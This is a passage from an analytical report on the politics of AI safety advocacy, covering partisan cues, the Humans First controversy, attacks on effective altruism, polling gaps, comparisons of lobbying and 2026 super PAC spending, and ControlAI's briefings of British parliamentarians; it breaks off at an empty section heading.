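In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 percent of Democrats. Congress had no clear partisan divide. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for AI, and Chuck Schumer's AI working group had two senators from each party.

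President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, gave Republicans a specific policy to oppose. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about military supplies, to make developers report on their most powerful models. It also contained long sections on discrimination, workers and civil rights, which gave Republicans who disliked those sections a reason to reject the whole order. About five weeks later, Trump promised to cancel it. The 2024 Republican platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI, and didn't mention extinction or effective altruism.

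Some Republicans kept working on AI risk. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight of AI's most extreme risks, including biological and nuclear weapons.

Advocates' political ties made it easier to label AI risk a Democratic cause. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump, and Sam Bankman-Fried was a major Democratic donor. Several officials who worked on AI for Biden later joined Anthropic. According to Curi and Caputo, the Trump White House and its allies think the company employs too many "Biden-era liberals".

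Neglecting Republicans might be an error by the standard used here, unlike having worked for a Democrat, because a seasoned lobbyist would have recruited some Republicans at the start. The Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023 but didn't rewrite its main bill to appeal to Republicans until April 2025.

### Cruz, Vance and the moratorium vote

In November 2024, shortly after Republicans won the Senate, Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy. He suggested that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute whose paper on open models had drawn criticism a year earlier, might have needed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which makes people disclose political work done for foreign interests. No prosecution is known to have followed. Cruz presented AI safety as something that European governments and the Biden administration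 were imposing on American companies. By September 2026, however, he was negotiating an AI safety bill with a Democrat.

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest signal of the Republican position in Paris on 11 February 2025, when he told a summit of world leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit. In June the Commerce Department removed the word "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. But Vance had at least looked at the argument for AI risk. In May he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI.

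Republicans then divided over whether states could regulate AI. That May the House passed a budget bill with a clause stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Cruz rewrote the clause in the Senate as a condition of federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, agreed with him on a five-year version but then moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against.

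The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he knew he had lost. The Republicans who had fought the clause, including 17 governors, mostly talked about children and states' rights. Still, a party with a settled position on AI regulation would probably not have voted this way. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew article that relays Politico's reporting, traces the later coalition against the industry to this clause.

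Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that after Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025, but by March he was accepting some rules on popular subjects such as child safety. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had already predicted opposition from both parties.

Advocates encouraged this cross-party anger. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the conservative broadcasters Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon among the signatories. In March FLI announced a declaration on AI that faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures had agreed in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)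 cautions that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They could still help a nervous Republican, who can cite Bannon without having to defend effective altruism.

### Humans First

The Center for AI Safety tried to build such a coalition itself. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, published the fullest account, *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In the summer of 2025 Joe Allen, who covered technology on Bannon's *War Room* programme, discussed a popular movement with the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. NBC News reported that the center had "incubated" the group and lent it money to start.

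Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, ran its left wing, and Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party activist who had helped organise Trump's rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, ran its right wing. In Florida, the group backed an AI bill proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis. Spitfire News reports that the bill had cleared the state senate.

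Within weeks, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacked Humans First, saying that effective altruists had created it because conservatives would never listen to them directly. ("Astroturf" is a campaign that pretends to be grassroots.) The Dossier has an interest in the dispute because its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council campaigns for Trump's AI plan.

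The Dossier was right about where Humans First came from, but it hasn't shown that Moskovitz's money reached the group or that donors chose its message. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. In Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Moskovitz hadn't given to the center for several years and that "we have not taken any money from him". The actual gap was about two years. Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders.

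In April Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. The progressives were to form a separate group. Kremer said the two sides had different vocabularies and ways of working, and that their members wouldn't trust a joint organisation. Transformer's reporting suggests that the accusations also played a significant part in the split. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

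The Dossier treated the change as an admission of guilt. It had called the nonpartisan group a front and then said the same of the conservative group, so no change of structure could have ended the accusation. Published accounts would have been harder to dismiss.

The accusations continued in June, when The Daily Wire described the group's populism as packaging. In July Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated a Fox News finding that Green Party members had organised some of its protests. That is weak evidence of hidden left-wing control, because Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up. The organiser of a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, told Transformer she had learned only that day who Kremer was. Some progressives had written to her beforehand, worried about the group's conservative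 links. A strongly partisan messenger that gains trust on one side loses it on the other.

Humans First still had some access to policymakers. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters signed its letter asking him to require safety tests before companies release their most powerful models. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the letter compared such tests to controls on nuclear material. Kremer was still meeting lawmakers on 22 July, and no office is known to have turned her away because of who founded the group.

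The founders should have foreseen questions about money after Politico's 2023 investigation of Horizon. Inexperience only partly explains this mistake, since they had asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, to help find a conservative leader, and he recommended Kremer. In August, a campaign called Irreplaceable started recruiting students for walkouts. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile report, says that one of the campaign's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety and that the campaign's website names no donors. Anyone who had watched the attacks on Humans First should have known that both would draw criticism.

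### The campaign against effective altruism

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism on 27 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The wider campaign began in September, within days of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump told the head of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner. He also wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change. This was a direct party cue because it tied AI, on which many Republicans were undecided, to climate change, on which they had long since taken sides.

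Mother Jones reports that sympathetic media joined in. The New York Post called effective altruists "woke elitists". Its story about the girlfriend of Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, barely discussed his work on AI. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, alleged "a coordinated campaign to scare people", which he said would benefit established companies. The Stanford Review made a similar accusation, based largely on personal connections.

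In the week of 21 September a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there, though AFP and others have called it a White House memo. So it shows what Trump's allies thought would persuade him, and doesn't commit the government to anything. The memo said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Amodei as a builder of the movement's network. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to him.

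Anthropic's leaders began distancing themselves from the movement before the memo. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more open with AFP. He admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, but saw the attention as a chance to explain them.

Many Democrats reject effective altruists, even though Republicans may see them as Democrats. The movement's critics on the left include The New Republic and a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company. The donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

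The administration still dealt with the companies despite the hostility. On 29 September, Anthropic and five others signed the voluntary safety pact at the White House. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the pact allows its commitments to be made law later, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

### After the midterms

The Republicans' defeat in November strengthened legislators who favour AI rules, but it could also strengthen the association of AI risk with the Democrats. Two days after the vote, *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026) presented FLI's statement on the Senate results. An advocate who celebrates a Democratic landslide under that title invites Republicans to conclude that the movement is a Democratic one, even if it is in fact winning.

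The association of AI risk with Democrats is only partly accurate. Democrats did campaign on AI data centres. Ynet reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned them in this cycle, compared with none from 2020 to 2024. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, adds that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But anger about data centres is different from fear that AI could cause human extinction, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

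Some advocates have tried to avoid depending on one party. Public First's network, for example, has separate PACs for Republicans and Democrats, according to Axios.

### Whether voters followed their leaders

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show a much smaller gap between the parties than the one in Washington. The table's 2025 figures come from Transformer, and its 2026 figures come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Politico poll grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, and the others grouped them by party.

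| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 72% | 61% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
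| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

Republicans seem to have gone from more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 to less worried in 2026. Pew asked the same question in 2021 and 2025, and most of the change between those surveys came from Democrats becoming more concerned. The later polls asked different questions, so the table can't show how fast the gap is growing.

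The two questions about humanity's survival are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In the Politico poll, which ran just as the administration's September campaign was starting, 43 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so. A month later, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans told ABC that the risk of extinction was high. The gap went from 9 points to 16, mostly because the Republican figure was lower. The research on cues would predict a wider gap, but the change in wording could also have produced it.

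Voters didn't favor the Democrats on AI, either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll in which slightly more people trusted Republicans than Democrats with AI. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, and that most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. A Republican legislator who votes for a testing requirement probably has more to fear from the president than from Republican voters.

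### Missteps, or success under a Democratic president

AI risk may have become identified with Democrats because advocates relied on Democratic donors and former Democratic officials and waited too long to recruit conservatives. The rival explanation is that any success under Biden would have provoked Republican opposition, however carefully advocates had behaved.

The early history fits the rival explanation better. Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order within weeks of its signing, when few of his voters had probably heard of effective altruism. On his first day back in office he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other directives at once, so the AI order could have been included even if it had no particular fault. Based on Lee's research, one would expect much the same for an issue with impeccable advocates.

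This explanation works less well for 2026, when Biden had been out of office for more than a year and the administration was attacking a particular movement by name. Opponents used advocates' money and friendships against them, but most of what they criticized had nothing to do with lobbying. Training advocates to lobby better would not have changed the movement's concern for shrimp, for example. Serious attacks also began only when the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown, which Trump opposed on economic and military grounds.

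Both explanations pay too little attention to who joined Trump. Technology investors who wanted few rules, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, became his supporters and advisers. Gage separates this "Tech Right" from the "MAGA Populists", who distrust the same companies. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, an interview with Shapira, Steinhauser blames the administration's position on money from the technology industry and says Trump's voters support safeguards. He runs an advocacy group that depends on this being true, though polls partly support him. Republicans might now be the party identified with AI safety if those investors had backed the Democrats.

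Advocates' missteps probably influenced the administration's choice of targets more than its decision to attack. Hawley and Blackburn knew about the same donors and kept supporting AI rules, and Wiblin thinks many other Republican senators quietly sympathise. The next Congress will test this support. By his count of seats, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives, even with every Democrat in favour.

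## How spending on AI safety lobbying compares with the technology industry's

AI safety advocates and critics of effective altruism disagree about which side has the money, and both can cite real figures because they count different kinds of money. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Critics of effective altruism describe almost the opposite, a network of billionaires rich enough to buy fellows, think tanks and protest movements.

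### What each kind of figure counts

| Kind of money | What the public figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | The cost of lobbying Congress and federal agencies | Advertising, most research and work with the press |
| Grants to think tanks | Gifts that donors publish or tax filings reveal | How much of the work is meant to persuade policymakers, and many corporate gifts |
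| Paid fellows | The budget of the organisation that pays them | The original donor, if the money came through a donor-advised fund |
| Super PACs | Money raised and spent on elections, with donors' names | The people behind a donor that is itself a company or non-profit |
| Political non-profits | Yearly totals, often published long after the election | Donors' names |

Even a group that exists to lobby spends only a small part of its budget on registered lobbying. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) needed at least $1.6 million a year in 2025. It declared $77,591 of lobbying for the first quarter of that year and $74,165 for the second, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports. Together, these amounts are about 19 percent of what it needed for those six months. The rest presumably went on research, events, administration and publicity.

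Comparing one side's grants with the other's lobbying can make either side seem better funded than it is. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI work in 2024, while technology companies spent $85.6 million on federal lobbying, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Most of the foundation's money wasn't for lobbying, and the industry's figure leaves out its own research, its advertising and its gifts to universities and think tanks. A critic who overlooked these differences could conclude that one foundation outspent the whole industry two to one.

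Counting only registered lobbying, by contrast, leaves too much out. Good Ventures' $11.8 million gift to Horizon in 2023 would not appear in any lobbying report, yet it was more than 20 times what CAIP spent on registered lobbying in its whole existence.

Company totals also cover a lot besides AI. The technology companies in the Axios count also lobbied on children's online safety, privacy, broadband and patents. *AI Lobby Expands* gives a more extreme example. The American Medical Association spent $21.2 million in a year on lobbying that included AI but was mostly about medicine. CAIP lobbied almost entirely on catastrophic AI risk.

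### Federal lobbying in recent reports

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology company. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record that quarter, and their figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table's figures for Google and Microsoft are quarterly averages for the first half of the year. They come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

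AI safety groups report much smaller amounts. Douglass Calidas, the head of government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation, filed a report of $230,000 for a single quarter (U.S. Senate, 2024). Sunny Gandhi, who handles politics for Encode, filed one for $50,000, apparently on Encode's behalf (U.S. Senate, 2025).

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
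| Google | January–June 2026, average | about $3.25 million |
| Microsoft | January–June 2026, average | about $2.5 million |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July–September 2024 | $230,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | April–June 2025 | $74,165 |
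| Encode | April–June 2025 | $50,000 |

The six companies together spent about $17.4 million in a quarter and the three safety groups about $354,000, a ratio of 49 to 1. If Anthropic is counted with the safety groups instead of the companies, the ratio drops to about 6 to 1, because Anthropic spent six times as much as the three groups combined.

Both ratios are approximate. The table omits Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, whose lobbying would widen the gap. It also omits the AI Policy Network and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which would narrow it, and the safety groups' figures are one to two years older than the companies'. If safety groups now spend three times as much as the table shows, the ratios fall to about 16 to 1 and 5 to 1. The industry spends much more on any reasonable assumption, but the size of the gap depends mostly on how Anthropic is classified.

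Counting all of Anthropic's lobbying as safety work overstates spending on AI safety. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists export controls, children's safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity among the subjects Anthropic raised with Congress and the White House. Some of these matter to AI safety advocates, but who pays for electricity is an ordinary business concern.

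The companies' figures aren't perfectly comparable either. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. POGO, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million, but the amounts they declared add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different definitions, but these can't change the sum of three published numbers. POGO may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which could count some money twice.

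CAIP's total is uncertain too. Legis1 put it at $483,720 after the first quarter of 2025 and $531,720 after the second, an increase of $48,000, but CAIP declared $74,165 for the second quarter. The earlier Legis1 page also credits one of CAIP's lobbyists with reports worth $531,720, more than it gives for the whole organisation, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists outside lobbyists for a client with nearly the same name, whereas Legis1 says CAIP used only its own staff. The evidence supports only a rough total of about half a million dollars, which Meta spends on lobbying in roughly eight days.

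### The industry's lobbying campaign of 2024

In the spring of 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade Congress that AI was less a threat to humanity than a business opportunity. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China.

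Politico reported that key lawmakers had already softened their language. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were that dangerous. He called licensing "the wrong path". Senator Todd Young, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models. In the same article, Ted Lieu demanded that a specific harm be named.

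The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and may have been sceptical without IBM's influence. ChatGPT had also been public for more than a year without a disaster, which would have calmed some legislators anyway. Advocates could have met Lieu's demand without much money. Some people who shared their fears thought the advocates had been too vague, and extra money wouldn't have fixed that.

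One reader complained that the reporter had treated philanthropy as sinister in his articles on Horizon but now treated corporate lobbying as normal. The complaint was only partly fair, since the new article called the companies' effort an "influence web". But a company lobbying for its own profits does seem to attract less curiosity than a foundation paying for advice on extinction risk, perhaps because people already understand the company's motive.

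The industry's advantage in lobbyists also grew. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. CAIP had three lobbyists. Many of the 3,570 raised AI only once or twice, and many worked for hospitals and banks, so the count is mostly a measure of how many other people were asking staffers for time to discuss AI.

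### Spending on the 2026 elections

The two sides were much closer in election spending. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, spent at least $54 million.

Meta, by contrast, was planning in February 2026 to spend its money on state contests, with $20 million going through a super PAC in California and $45 million through its American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The final amounts may differ.

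The same article reports that Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First. The next table shows how the ratio changes if that pledge counts as industry money, and if Meta's plans count at full value.

| Way of counting | Industry | Safety | Industry dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks only | $54 million | $63 million | 0.9 |
| Anthropic's pledge moved to industry | $74 million | $43 million | 1.7 |
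| Meta's plans added | $119 million | $63 million | 1.9 |
| Both changes | $139 million | $43 million | 3.2 |

Moving the pledge is correct only if Public First's $63 million includes it, which it may not. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) cites an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Even with that condition, Anthropic's money could have freed other donors' money for campaigns.

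Some analysts would count all of Anthropic's money as industry spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and political non-profits before the midterms. If all of Public First is counted as industry, the safety side consists of a few small groups that oppose both Public First and the rest of the industry.

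Other published totals are lower than the networks' own. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The difference may be because the networks include state races, transfers to other committees or advertising by non-profits.

Both sides hide some of their donors. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without naming its funders (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Public First also has a non-profit arm, Public First Action. Former members of Congress from both parties run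 Public First, so inexperience doesn't explain the secrecy.

### What the money won

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, or 85 percent, with two not yet called when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59 percent. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was better at winning elections. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* notes that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Those who lost included Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom two super PACs linked to the network had supported with $4.8 million.

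The safety side outspent its opponents in the most expensive contest but lost. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an opponent of AI rules in his place.

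The network also lost a donor because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In an internal message relayed by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, had better results. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both lost, though Flint might have lost anyway in a year when so many Republicans did.

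### How candidates treated the endorsements

AI money embarrassed some of the candidates it was meant to help. After the super PAC Leading the Future endorsed Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, she told a reporter that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesperson stressed that she hadn't asked for the endorsement. After the reporter contacted the super PAC, Hoyle issued a friendlier statement about not ignoring industry, then revised it several times. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* also reports that Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois legislature, said he didn't want help from a committee that Meta funds.

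Public First's support caused similar trouble, even though it was campaigning for stricter rules. Opponents attacked Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener in California for benefiting from it. Both won, and so far there is little sign that the attacks hurt them much. But opponents can say a candidate has "AI money" without explaining which AI company it came from or what that company wants. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about three quarters said that support from AI-linked committees would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to Arab48. People often say this about money in politics and then vote for their party anyway.

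Support from Leading the Future didn't reliably change what candidates said. The group spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California was closer to Leading the Future's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

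The money may have had more effect on legislators who never received any. Calidas told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties feared a repeat of 2024. That year, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent $133 million and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. Election records don't show when a member decides not to sponsor an AI bill. However, many members have now seen candidates win by attacking technology companies, so the fear may fade.

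### What the gap means for inexperienced advocates

A small group has fewer chances to repair a bad impression. In the earlier illustration, a staffer who had met one unreliable advocate needed to meet nine reliable ones to regain the same trust. CAIP said it met the most important offices about once a quarter. At that rate, nine good meetings would take more than two years, which is longer than CAIP lasted. A company whose lobbyists visited every month would need nine months. If the staffer thinks of all safety groups as one cause, other groups' meetings would also help, and three groups that each visited quarterly could recover about as fast as the company.

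Losing an argument also does less harm to a large company than to a small group. Meta can send a different lobbyist, hire a former aide to the lawmaker it offended or work through a trade association. A small group that loses an office's trust may have nobody else to send, and its donors may soon hear about the problem.

Equal spending wouldn't give the two sides equal influence either, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The federal law his own side wants would also need 60 votes, and the Senate has already rejected one attempt to override state rules.

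The best evidence for the view that the safety side is richer comes from grants and fellowships. Open Philanthropy's gifts to Horizon and RAND in 2023 were large for such a specialised subject, and no company is known to have paid for so many AI fellows in Congress. Companies' gifts to think tanks are harder to trace, though, so even this comparison is uncertain. Critics can also fairly point to the 2026 super PAC figures, which show that Public First slightly outspent its main rival.

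Registered lobbying supports the opposite view, as does the money that technology executives spend outside AI committees. Public Citizen calculated that AI executives who met Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects connected with him, according to Common Dreams. Miller and colleagues put Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's political giving in this election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors have many other interests, including taxes and cryptocurrency, but their donations may still make a president more willing to listen to them on AI.

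Steinhauser's claim about "all of the money" was therefore an exaggeration, even though he is an experienced political organiser. Anthropic was one of the three companies whose lobbying POGO had added up, and the article noted that some of them favoured more oversight. A staffer who knew about Public First's $63 million would have reason to doubt whatever he said next. He could have said "The companies spend far more on lobbyists than we do", which would have been accurate and almost as useful.

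## Evidence that blunt or inexperienced advocates can succeed

The gap in lobbying budgets would matter less if a few people with a frightening message could persuade legislators on a small budget. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, says it has done so in Britain with about three advisers and no parliamentary contacts when it started. Its results are the best evidence against the advice to soften warnings of extinction, but nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

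### ControlAI's briefings in Westminster

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings with members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She first looked for politicians who already cared about AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to strangers. She wrote again to anyone who didn't answer, and tried to end each meeting by asking who else she should see. A briefing took about 45 minutes and included one clear request, to support ControlAI's public statement. About one in three politicians agreed, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support anything so strongly worded.

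García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" prompted the question "How so?", which she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she handed the politician the 2023 statement on extinction risk to read the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it, so the politician didn't have to take her word for it. If someone suspected the chief executives of hype, she pointed to scientists with nothing to sell and to employees who had risked losing their shares by speaking out.

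She also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she counts only actions, such as a signature, an introduction or an offer to sponsor an event. Her test is stricter than the one most advocates in Washington have applied to their own meetings.

ControlAI later said it had briefed more than 150 parliamentarians. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that there were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of whom sat in Westminster. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. lgonza discloses belonging to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

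The conversion rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. It also doesn't account for all the signatures. If each of the roughly 160 meetings was with a different politician, about 78 people signed after a briefing, which leaves more than 40 who signed without one. Some of them may have felt safer signing because a former AI minister and a former defence secretary already had.

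ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the campaign itself. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority. It then says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Signatories don't have to say they personally expect AI to kill anyone, and Labour MPs who sign are only asking their own government to do what it promised. Britain had also signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which called for urgent work to understand risks including loss of control, as the House of Lords Library notes.

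lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest at recruiting politicians. The table uses lgonza's totals for four of the campaigns, with a separate calculation for MPs, who have more power than peers or members of devolved legislatures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
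| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI looks much less exceptional if only MPs are counted. It recruited them about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. But those campaigns worked on causes that already had wide support, and the Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little. ControlAI's three advisers still did well to match an established climate campaign while working on a subject most politicians had barely considered.

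Some signatories have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system in an emergency, four months before Ted Lieu introduced a similar bill in Congress. Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

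ControlAI has had much less access to the people who make policy. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. One reader of García Martínez's account inferred from her success that if a stranger can win a legislator's support by describing a danger, a company lobbyist with something pleasant to offer should be able to win even more.

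ControlAI's campaign is better evidence that blunt advocates can succeed than that inexperienced ones can. Its advisers began without contacts, but they worked full-time and practised constantly. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort in London by July 2026.

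### A beginner in Washington

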